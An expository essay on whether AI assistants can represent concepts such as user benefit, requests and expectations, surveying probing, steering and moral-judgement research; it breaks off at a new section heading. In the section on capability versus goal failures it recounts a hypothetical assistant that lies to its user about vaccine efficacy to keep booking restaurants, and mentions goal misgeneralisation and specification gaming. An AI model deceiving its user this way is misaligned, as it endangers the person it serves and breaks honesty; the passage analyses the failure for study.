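# Whether AI Assistants Can Represent the Concepts Needed for Ethical Judgement

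## The worry that an assistant may lack the concepts ethical judgement needs

An AI assistant is an AI agent, usually built on a large language model, that plans and acts for a user through natural language. People ask assistants to answer messages, compare prices, plan trips and book restaurant tables. To act well towards its user, an assistant needs some grasp of what benefits the user, what they have asked for and what they expect to happen. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warned that advanced assistants might be unable to represent these concepts.

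Booking a restaurant table is their example of what an assistant does. A user asks for a table in the evening. Because it lacks the details, the assistant asks about cuisine, place and time and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, offers the user some options and fills in the restaurant's online form. In 2024 this was mostly still a prospect. PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) reported that by August 2026 ChatGPT users could book a table through Yelp without leaving the chat. On 24 November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that makes restaurant reservations, in Britain. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), British regulators expect providers to give customers meaningful control over how much the agent does alone. The CMA (2026), the British competition and consumer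 regulator, added that the law already requires businesses to treat people fairly and to protect their customers' interests. That duty falls on the firm, whether or not its agent can tell what is in a customer's interest.

Suppose a user types, "Can you get us a table somewhere nice on Friday?" A booking benefits the user if it leaves them better off than they would otherwise have been. A table at a much-praised restaurant doesn't do that if the user's coeliac daughter can eat nothing there, and the user hasn't mentioned her. The assistant also has to interpret the request. The sentence is literally a question about what the assistant can do, but the user plainly wants a booking, whereas a user who asks "Is that place by the station any good?" has not requested one. The assistant must also judge how the user would expect it to make the booking. Most users would expect it to fill in a form,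 but few would expect it to pay a £100 deposit, or to hold tables at four restaurants and cancel three of them on Friday afternoon.

What benefits a user, what they asked for and what they expect can all differ. An assistant that cancels dinner because the user is short of money may benefit them, even though nobody asked it to. A £100 deposit may secure the table the user wanted and still be an unpleasant surprise. A user with a heart condition can ask for a steakhouse, get one as they expected, and be worse off for it.

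### Where the warning comes from

These cases correspond to an account of alignment that Gabriel and colleagues give in their chapter on values. They propose that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits the user, at the user's request, in the way the user expects. They reject simpler standards because each has a problem. An assistant that only follows instructions will follow ones that are harmful or based on a factual mistake. An assistant that aims directly at what the user truly wants might make better choices, but the user could gradually stop being involved in them and lose control of their own life. The conditions about requests and expectations limit how the assistant can pursue the user's benefit.

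The account makes the warning specific, but the authors call it tentative, and it covers only the relation between assistant and user. They argue that developers and society have claims of their own, so an assistant should be loyal to its user but not too loyal.

The warning comes two chapters later, in two sentences of a discussion of safety. It is that advanced assistants "may not have the capability to represent complex concepts" that bear on their own ethical impact. The examples given are the concepts of benefiting the user, of when the user asks, and of the way the user expects to be benefited. An assistant might therefore lack the concepts that make up the standard for judging it.

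They offer two partial reasons. First, the assistant's user model, meaning what it represents about the person it is helping, may be too coarse. It might disregard users' specific needs, for example by recommending the same popular basement restaurant to everyone, including a user in a wheelchair. Second, the world is complex and unpredictable, which makes it hard to determine whether an action will be a net benefit. An evening out costs money, cuts into sleep, and may cheer the user up or end in a quarrel. Weighing these effects requires some view of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

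These reasons do not fully support the warning. Human assistants also have difficulty predicting net benefit, and a friend who cannot foresee whether a dinner will do someone good still has the concept of doing someone good. So the second reason makes it likely that assistants will misjudge benefit, but not that they will be unable to represent it. The coarse user model is a stronger reason, because an assistant that cannot tell how one person's needs differ from another's has at best a vague idea of benefiting a particular user. Neither reason gives much cause to expect that an assistant would fail to recognise a request. Gabriel and colleagues cite no experiment for the warning, which is a conjecture in a work meant to anticipate problems.

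This worry has also drawn less notice than the rest of the work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), which summarises the 2024 report for a catalogue of AI risks, lists twenty risks. These include assistants misaligned with their users' interests, but not missing concepts, which would be one cause of such misalignment.

### Lacking a skill and pursuing the wrong goal

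Gabriel and colleagues list the warning under capability failures, which happen when a system lacks a skill it needs for the task. Training may never have required the skill, or the system may have learnt a brittle version that breaks down in new situations. Capability failures differ from goal-related failures, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal.

A game-playing agent shows how the second kind arises. Its designers wanted it to learn to reach a coin, and they trained it on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran competently to the right and ignored it. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it pursued a goal its designers had not intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The 2024 report also discusses specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in the objective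 its designers wrote down.

In one of the report's hypothetical cases, an assistant schedules meetings for a user who, during training, likes to hold them in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user would rather avoid restaurants, but the assistant keeps booking them and persuades the user to attend by lying about how well a vaccine works. The user falls ill. This assistant lacks little skill, since planting a useful false belief requires it to represent what the user believes and how the user will react. A cruder assistant might make the same booking, with the same result, because nothing in it connects infection with harm to the user. The cruder assistant needs a concept it does not have, but giving the first assistant more concepts would not change its aim and might make it better at lying.

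An observer cannot tell from the outcome which type of failure occurred. Gabriel and colleagues in effect concede this, because they use the same phrase about benefit, asking and expectation to describe how a goal-related failure might look to the user. One type of failure can also lead to the other. Developers want metrics of benefit and harm partly so that they can train on them, but Gabriel and colleagues think it nearly impossible to evaluate every consideration that matters. If the training signal never distinguishes what helped the user from what merely pleased the user, training never requires the assistant to distinguish them, which is the first of the two routes to a missing skill.

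### How a language model becomes an assistant

Whether an assistant has these concepts depends on what its training could have put there. A language model begins as a program that predicts text. Given "Someone opened the", it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or piece of a word), and "door" should come out well above "chair". Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the words that actually come next in real documents receive higher probability. The usual penalty for each word is

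−log P(next word | preceding words),

summed over the text. With natural logarithms, a model that gave "door" a probability of 0.6 incurs a penalty of about 0.5, and one that gave it 0.05 incurs a penalty of about 3. Nobody has to label anything. GPT-3, an early large model, trained on some 300 billion data points in this way.

No one defines benefit for the model in this process, but the text is full of people doing each other favours, making requests, and complaining that something was not what they expected. Someone guessing how to continue "She thanked him, because without the loan she" will do better with some idea of how a loan can help a person. This is a reason to think that prediction could produce such concepts as a by-product, though it does not show that it has.

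After this stage, a model continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Developers can make it act as an assistant by instructing it to do so (prompting) or by training it further on examples of good conversations (fine-tuning). In a more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate conversations as good or bad, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any conversation. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. In a variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rates the conversations using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

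An assistant gets most of its direct instruction in what counts as good help during the feedback stage, and that instruction is rough. Raters see the conversation but not what happened to the user afterwards. They also disagree, and developers often reduce their disagreement to a single verdict, which Gabriel and colleagues note can leave minority views underrepresented. The score may also reflect something easier to detect than the property the developers had in mind. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a hate speech classifier that learns to react to any mention of an identity group, because such mentions usually accompany hate speech.

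When a message arrives, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the lists for the surrounding text, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's lists. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The word "bank" starts as the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or savings, but after a few layers the two lists differ because the context has altered them. The numbers carry no labels, but researchers can record them, compare them across thousands of messages and change them to see how the model responds. If an assistant has a concept of request or benefit, its hidden states should contain some trace of it.

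### Three answers the evidence could support

The assistant may lack the concepts entirely, which is the literal reading of the 2024 warning. In that case, nothing inside the assistant distinguishes bookings that serve the user from bookings that don't, and its good choices come from matching the message to familiar patterns of text. It would probably do well on ordinary requests and fail in no consistent way on unusual ones.

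The concepts may instead be present but coarse, or drawn along different lines from ours. The assistant would then sort restaurants into better and worse for the user, but by something close to benefit, such as good reviews or what pleases most customers. The hate-speech classifier has this defect. The assistant's errors would be systematic and would affect people whose needs are unusual. The worry about a coarse user model fits this possibility better than the possibility that the concepts are absent.

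An assistant may also have the concepts but fail to use them. For example, when asked directly whether a restaurant up two flights of stairs suits a wheelchair user, it might say no and explain why, yet book that restaurant halfway through a long task for a wheelchair user. The user suffers the same harm as if the assistant lacked the concepts, but the cause is different, and teaching the assistant more about wheelchairs would not help. The assistant could have a wrong goal, or it could have lost track of the relevant fact during the long task.

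The answer may differ between the three concepts. An assistant could recognise requests very well but have only a vague idea of what its user expects.

Gabriel and colleagues could not have settled the question in 2024. The first assistants of the kind they discussed, such as Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, had appeared only in the second half of 2023. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that the models of that time showed some ability to plan but needed human help to do it well. Agents now complete the booking they used as an example. But a completed booking is poor evidence about an agent's concepts, because many bookings would succeed whichever of the three answers is correct.

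Philosophers and AI researchers have encountered the same difficulty with moral judgement in general. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew earlier in 2026 between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. Tests that look only at outputs face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath. Competence in the fullest sense would require more than concepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack it if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. An assistant could represent what benefits its user without caring about it, so whether it has the concepts is a more modest question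 and easier to test.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, objected that existing tests give models prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. Their own evaluation scores five abilities separately, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when information is missing, which is what a booking assistant must do before it asks about the time or the wheelchair. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to the cases it gave to eight models. The noise changed how many relevant features the models listed but left the content of those features largely the same. This counts against the view that models have no grasp of what matters morally, at least in cases like these. It doesn't show whether the same models can tell what matters to one particular user,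 or whether they would act on it in the middle of a task.

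## What it means for a model to represent a concept, and how this is tested

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation. In that sense, an assistant represents whatever it processes, so it trivially represents benefit. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three widely accepted conditions from that field and sets out how to test language models against them. Under these conditions, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and a particular state could misrepresent the property.

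Suppose an assistant reads descriptions of restaurants, half of them up a flight of stairs. Its hidden states carry information about stairs if someone who saw only the numbers could tell, better than by guessing, which restaurants have them. Harding measures this by mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h is the hidden state and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Before anyone looks at the numbers, the uncertainty about stairs is 1 bit. If the numbers typically leave the odds at nine to one, about 0.47 bits remain, and the hidden states carry the other 0.53.

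Something can carry information about a thing without representing it, because representation also requires that the information be used. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink in the factory that printed it, but as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, the map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. An assistant's hidden states might likewise carry information about stairs only because descriptions of upstairs restaurants tend to mention the view. If the assistant would choose the same restaurants without that information, it doesn't represent stairs in the relevant sense.

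The condition about error separates representing something from indicating it. Smoke carries information about fire, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation may be false. A smoke alarm can be wrong about a fire because it is meant to detect one. An assistant's hidden state can be wrong about stairs if it leads the assistant to treat a basement restaurant as step-free. An assistant that occasionally makes this mistake still represents access, and one that sometimes misjudges what is good for its user may still represent benefit.

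Yetman rejects this last condition. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, so inaccuracy need not explain failure. Yetman instead requires that the system be able to use the information, that using it support robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and that the state help cause that behaviour. Harding also ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman thinks that having a map should help explain how a driver gets from any point in the city to any other. For example, an assistant's hidden states might register stairs when the user asks about them, but not when the assistant is filling in a booking form. On Harding's account, the assistant would represent stairs for answering questions but not for booking, while on Yetman's it may not represent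 them at all, because the behaviour isn't robust.

### Using a word and having the concept

Having a concept means being able to sort cases by whether it applies and infer what follows when it does. A waiter can say "gluten-free" in all the right sentences without being able to do either, and so bring a coeliac child noodles in soy sauce, which usually contains wheat. A cook who has never heard the term may still know exactly which dishes make the child ill. A system trained to predict text is unusually likely to learn a word without learning to sort or infer with it.

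Yetman describes a study by McCoy and colleagues, who tested whether BERT, an early language model, could judge if one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer that the second sentence followed if it used only words from the first. By that rule, "The waiter thanked the guest" follows from "The guest thanked the waiter". BERT scored well on common test sets, where this shortcut worked, but failed on a test set that McCoy and colleagues built so that the shortcut gave wrong answers.

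MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey of research on moral judgement in models, reports a similar gap for moral vocabulary. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, were consistent both in endorsing abstract values and in judging concrete cases. But the values explained only 1–10% of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17–38% for people. The human figure isn't high either, so a weak link between someone's values and their judgements doesn't by itself show that they lack a concept.

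### Testing behaviour on varied cases

The easiest test is to vary the case and check whether the answer changes when it should. If a user mentions a wheelchair, the assistant's choice of restaurant should change when the researcher adds a flight of stairs, but not when the researcher changes the restaurant's name. The cases also need to differ from anything in the training text, because otherwise the model might be recalling an answer.

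Li and colleagues, whose experiment Yetman recounts, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on millions of transcripts of Othello, a game in which players capture discs by flipping them. The transcripts listed only moves, such as A4 and E6, without describing the rules or the board. When the researchers asked the model to continue a game, 99.99% of its moves were legal. They then trained it again on transcripts that left out a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which it could not have done by recalling memorized games.

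The result doesn't show how the model did it. Yetman compares the model to Maha, a driver who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she brings them home, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every corner out of habit in a town where that happens to work. If she fails, she may still have had a good map but been stopped by roadworks. Success on varied cases therefore makes it more likely that the model represents the concept but doesn't prove it, and failure doesn't rule it out.

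The facsimile problem, which Haas and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, is this difficulty applied to moral judgement. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning the answer displays. The training data make the problem worse. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, models have in effect memorised experts' moral test questions and the published commentary on the answers.

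Haas and colleagues want tests designed to show that a model is incompetent. The questions should be new and hard to answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case on which few people have published an opinion. Testers should also vary the wording and format of each question. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

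Other tests on the list are meant to provide positive evidence that a model's answers depend on morally relevant features. Testers would write each question with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the model's answer, but moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. A model that answers many such pairs correctly is sorting cases by something close to the relevant feature, which is a good part of having the concept.

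*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* extends the adversarial idea to the model's reasons. It challenges each step of a model's argument with standard critical questions, on the theory that an imitation will fail when questioned about a particular inference. This is more demanding than checking verdicts, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* have received too much attention in evaluations. But the training text contains rebuttals and replies to rebuttals as well as arguments, so a good enough imitation could pass this test too.

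Rewording a moral question can change a model's answer. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, asked models to pick the moral of a fable and found that the best ones contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases when the framing changed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that model ratings then matched human ratings less well, to a degree that varied by model. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The results also have more than one possible explanation, since a model may understand the moral of a fable but answer wrongly because of the question's format.

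### Reading a concept from the hidden states

To find out how an answer came about, researchers have to look inside the model, and a probe is the usual first step. Suppose someone wants to know whether an assistant's hidden states distinguish requests from other messages. They collect 2,000 messages and label each one as a request or not. They run the model on every message and save the hidden state at a chosen layer. On most of these states they train a classifier, usually one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

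score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The classifier labels a message a "request" if its score is positive. Researchers then test the classifier on the messages they held back. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, with requests at one end and other messages at the other.

The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the property from information that the model never combines. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt: the fact that somebody can follow the clues doesn't show that I can, but if a child can follow them, surely I can too. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the information is there in usable form. But a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing, because the model might still be able to use what a simple classifier can't extract, just as an adult might follow clues that defeat a child.

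The model computes its hidden state from the message, so the state can't contain more information about the message than the message itself does. A probe can show that a property is easy to read from the hidden state, but whether the model made it easier to read depends on how easy it already was to read from the words.

Suppose the probe for requests is right 95% of the time. Vocabulary alone might explain most of that accuracy. If most of the requests contain "please" or "book", a second classifier trained only on word counts, without using the model, might reach 93%. The probe is then better by only 2 percentage points out of a possible 7. Now suppose the researcher rewrites the messages so that requests and other messages share the same vocabulary ("Can you book a table there?" against "I hear you can book a table there"), and the word-count classifier drops to 55%. If the probe still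 scores 95%, it beats that classifier by 40 points out of a possible 45, and the model's hidden states must reflect more than vocabulary.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this the general rule for reading probe scores. Every score needs a floor, which is what some declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the informative number is

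share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a ceiling of 100%, the two invented probes recover 29% and 89% of the headroom. Garg shows that headroom can disappear in two ways. The simple inputs may come to predict nearly everything, which raises the floor, or the full input may stop revealing the property, which lowers the ceiling. If the ceiling falls, a poor score reflects the data and not the model. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies and then tested them on noisier ones. The probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best attainable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score did not show that the representation had decayed.

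Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing studies. An early probe of Othello-GPT identified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, below the 80% possible from knowing only which player had placed each disc and ignoring flips. A later probe, which tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, reached 99% against a floor of 81%, so the model does keep track of flips, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs". Probes for whether statements were true did little better than guessing from the wording when the statements compared numbers. However, probes trained on those statements correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translation, where wording gave no help. In a study of users' attributes, such as age and education, the wording of the conversations accounted for nearly the whole score.

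A probe that beats its baseline may still have detected a property that merely correlates with the intended one. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Yetman discusses, trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with 72–97% accuracy. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had presumably detected something that only accompanied truth in the original set. Garg found that other probes, trained on both plain and negated statements about cities, classified negated statements on a new subject almost perfectly. The choice of training cases probably explains some of this difference. A probe for benefit to the user could fail in the same way. If the restaurant that is better for the user nearly always has better reviews, a probe trained on those examples may well detect better reviews instead of benefit.

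### Changing the hidden states

To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which a probe score can't show, researchers change the hidden states and see what happens to the output. In steering, they add a direction v to the hidden state h with some strength a, so that the model continues its computation from h + av. In removal, they delete the part of the state that lies along the direction, or switch off a component of the model. In swapping, they run the model on two messages that differ in one respect, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match the run the state came from. If a state copied from "Can you book a table there?" makes the model respond to "Is it any good there?" by starting a booking, the state carries information about requests, and the model uses that information.

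Othello-GPT again gives the clearest example. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to its hidden states that changed how it represented a single disc, from "yours" to "mine". The model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board, even though no sequence of moves it had received led to that board. This showed that the model used its representation of the board to predict moves. It also showed that the model could use a mistaken representation, and Harding's third condition requires that such errors be possible.

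Interventions can also change what large models write. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. It is less clear from this result whether the model relies on the pattern at ordinary strength, since such a large increase may have effects that ordinary processing never produces.

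In most experiments of this kind, an intervention aimed at one property may damage another, because the same numbers can carry several properties at once. Harding considers a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference for "waves" disappears. The model may have needed that information, or the removal may have damaged its information about which noun is the subject. Harding proposes checking that probes for the other property still work after the removal.

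The other difficulty is redundancy. Yetman gives the example of a house fire in which lightning and a burning pan of fat are each enough to burn the house down. Preventing one would not save the house, but Yetman says it would be a mistake to conclude that it played no part. Similarly, a model may have two routes to the same answer, so it may have used something even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Researchers can check by running the model again on the same message with the other route blocked.

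Many experiments take a direction from a probe and steer with it. Sadeghi and Becker found in November 2026 that this is often the wrong direction to use. The reason is easiest to see with two numbers. Suppose that a concept raises each of two numbers in the hidden state by 2, that the first number also varies widely for unrelated reasons (a variance of 4), and that the second hardly varies (0.25). If the two vary independently, the best reader divides each shift by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 8, and so relies almost entirely on the second number. But someone who wants to imitate the concept's effect should raise both numbers equally. In Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a single formula covers both extremes and everything between them:

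w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept, Σ describes how the states otherwise vary, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, the formula gives the best reader in the two-number example, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages.

They tested this range of directions on three open models, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, and compared directions only at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Reading worked best at a moderate λ, close to the average variance recorded in Σ. At that λ, an example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain difference. The best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for reading was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.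 For truthfulness, the best reading direction moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the plain difference did, but for sentiment it did about as well as the plain difference.

Researchers looking for a representation of benefit inside an assistant might find a direction they can use to read benefit accurately, steer the assistant with it, see little change, and conclude that the assistant has the information but doesn't use it. That conclusion would be premature if they had tried only that direction. An effective intervention can also mislead, because a state that stands for "well-reviewed restaurant" would change an assistant's bookings in much the same way as one that stands for "good for this user". To tell the two apart, researchers need to test the intervention on varied cases, as they would in a behavioural test, including cases where the two differ, such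 as a well-reviewed restaurant where the user's coeliac daughter can eat nothing.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

A sceptic may accept all such results and still deny that the model's states are about benefit, or about anything outside text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (the text itself) cannot learn meaning (the link between text and what people use it to talk about). In their best-known illustration, which *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be useless once one of the speakers needs advice about something new, because it has never encountered the things they discuss.

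Their view implies that a model will be fluent on familiar matters and fail on unfamiliar ones. In a passage Yetman quotes, they held that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to handle new inputs. Othello-GPT handled new games without doing so. Patel and Pavlick found something similar for colour. They gave a GPT model 60 numerical colour codes paired with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. They then rotated the colour scheme, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, which is modest but more than memorised pairs would have produced.

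These results count against the prediction more than against the argument behind it. The moves of an Othello game determine the position on the board, so a model can recover the position from form alone. A defender of Bender and Koller can say that Othello-GPT has learnt the structure of its transcripts without learning what a board is. Yetman, who thinks the evidence for representations is strong, takes no position on whether they represent the world or only features of text.

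Harding surveys replies on which meaning does not require the direct contact that the octopus lacks. Piantadosi and Hill, and separately Pavlick, argue that a state's meaning depends on its inferential role, which is what gives rise to the state and what it leads to within the system. On this view, a model has the concept of benefit to the extent that its states connect debts, allergies, lost sleep and good company with people being better or worse off. The view predicts that a model can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and that tests of inference will reveal the degree. It does not easily explain how these inferences come to be about actual people and meals, so Pavlick adds a causal theory of reference.

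Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can refer to things because what they do makes them members of the right sort of linguistic community. Someone who knows coeliac disease only by name can still ask a question about it, because other speakers have fixed what the term refers to. If models inherit reference in this way, their statements about benefit are about benefit even if they are poor, so almost nothing follows about how well models will perform. Mollo and Millière, by contrast, think that a model's states come to represent the world only if its training task involves the world, and that the tuning that follows text prediction encourages such tasks.

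For a user, whether an assistant grasps a concept matters more than whether its words refer to it. If an assistant sends a family to the wrong restaurant, it doesn't help them that its word "benefit" refers to benefit. The inferential account is the most useful of the three replies for this purpose because it lets researchers test for a concept piece by piece. Bender and Koller's argument also applies less directly to present assistants than to the octopus, because developers train assistants on people's ratings as well as on text. To the extent that the argument still applies, it probably applies more to benefit than to requests. Whether a message is a request depends largely on its words and on conventions that are abundant in text, but whether a dinner did someone good depends on what happened to them afterwards, which the text often leaves out and the raters never saw.

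## How language models encode right, wrong, good and bad

Philosophers have given a reason to doubt that anyone could learn what is good or bad from descriptions alone. In 1981 John McDowell argued that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that can be stated without evaluative words. For example, a considerate waiter brings the bill quickly to a couple with a tired toddler, but holds it back from a couple who have just got engaged. Someone who didn't see the point of being considerate could watch a hundred such evenings and still not know what the waiter should do at the next table. Philosophers call this lack of a common feature shapelessness. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) states the moral version: the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural feature in common. If this is true, a system that learns by finding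 patterns in descriptions would find none that matches a moral concept.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, replied that people learn moral words from a finite number of cases. A child hears adults call some acts unkind, then applies the word to new acts and mostly agrees with other speakers. The child could not do this if the new acts had nothing in common with the old ones. Descriptive facts also affect moral judgement. Someone who hears that a friend broke a promise may disapprove, stop disapproving on hearing that breaking it saved a life, and disapprove again on hearing that it also led to several deaths.

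Tsu offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this reply. A defender can accept that each verdict depends on the facts of its case but deny that the same facts recur from case to case. Vayrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in context*, suspects that shapelessness has little to do with evaluation in particular. The places people call "nearby" have no particular distance in common either, yet people can learn the word.

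Both sides have in mind a learner who starts from descriptions free of evaluation, but a language model's training text is full of evaluations. People write that the waiter was thoughtful and that the diners thanked him, and reviewers who call an evening ruined usually explain why. Many of these words are what philosophers call thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" and "generous" do. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argued that anyone who thinks the two parts inseparable must also accept shapelessness. But a model trained on thick words gets the evaluation along with the description. It can learn "considerate" partly from the word's connections with "thanked" and "rude", and those connections reflect the outlook that McDowell's outsider lacks. So shapelessness, even if true, need not stop a model from learning evaluative concepts. It does suggest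 that a model might fail on cases that nobody has described in evaluative terms.

### One circuit for every kind of verdict

A model completing "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong". The parts of the model that cause this difference could be responding to the moral question, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged, or only to the word "morally". Most earlier studies compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which can't separate these possibilities. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) added the comparisons needed to separate them.

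The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, with one version better than the other. Five annotators, who knew neither the intended categories nor the expected results, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators picked the intended better version and the intended kind of standard.

| What the versions differ in | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
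|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence (the agent's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
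| Quality of a thing (no conduct judged) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

They gave these phrases to 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". They scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones.

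The search for the parts that produce the verdict concentrated on attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers ran a model on the version about mocking the child, swapped in one head's output from the version about comforting, and recorded how far the score moved. They repeated this for every head, and for each pair they worked out

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|.

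Without the division, one could wrongly conclude that most of a model is devoted to morality. In a preliminary comparison of moral pairs with descriptive ones, 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, because nearly all effects were larger there.

For the main test, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral on a separate set of 73 pairs. Their share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, which suggests that these heads are not specific to morality. The ratio of the moral share to the other was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96), and the researchers had decided in advance to treat anything from 0.8 to 1.25 as no meaningful difference. The heads were not merely detecting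 the word "morally", since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

The models also relied on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed about a fifth of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and slightly more on pairs about other norms, compared with about 1% for random heads. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, an older benchmark by other researchers, the same replacement removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The result was weaker when the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B". In only six or seven of the 14 models did removing these heads do more damage than removing any of the random sets. This exception matters for assistants, which choose between options such as restaurants more often than they complete sentences with "good" or "bad".

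The ten heads are only part of how the models reach a verdict. The researchers also computed the average difference between hidden states for acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs. Adding this one direction made every kind of verdict more favourable in all 14 models. A harvest, a hedge and a crying child have very little in common descriptively, so this is some evidence that text supplies a general distinction between good and bad. But it doesn't fully answer McDowell, because verbs such as "mocking" and "hacking" already express much of the evaluation.

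### Good for a person

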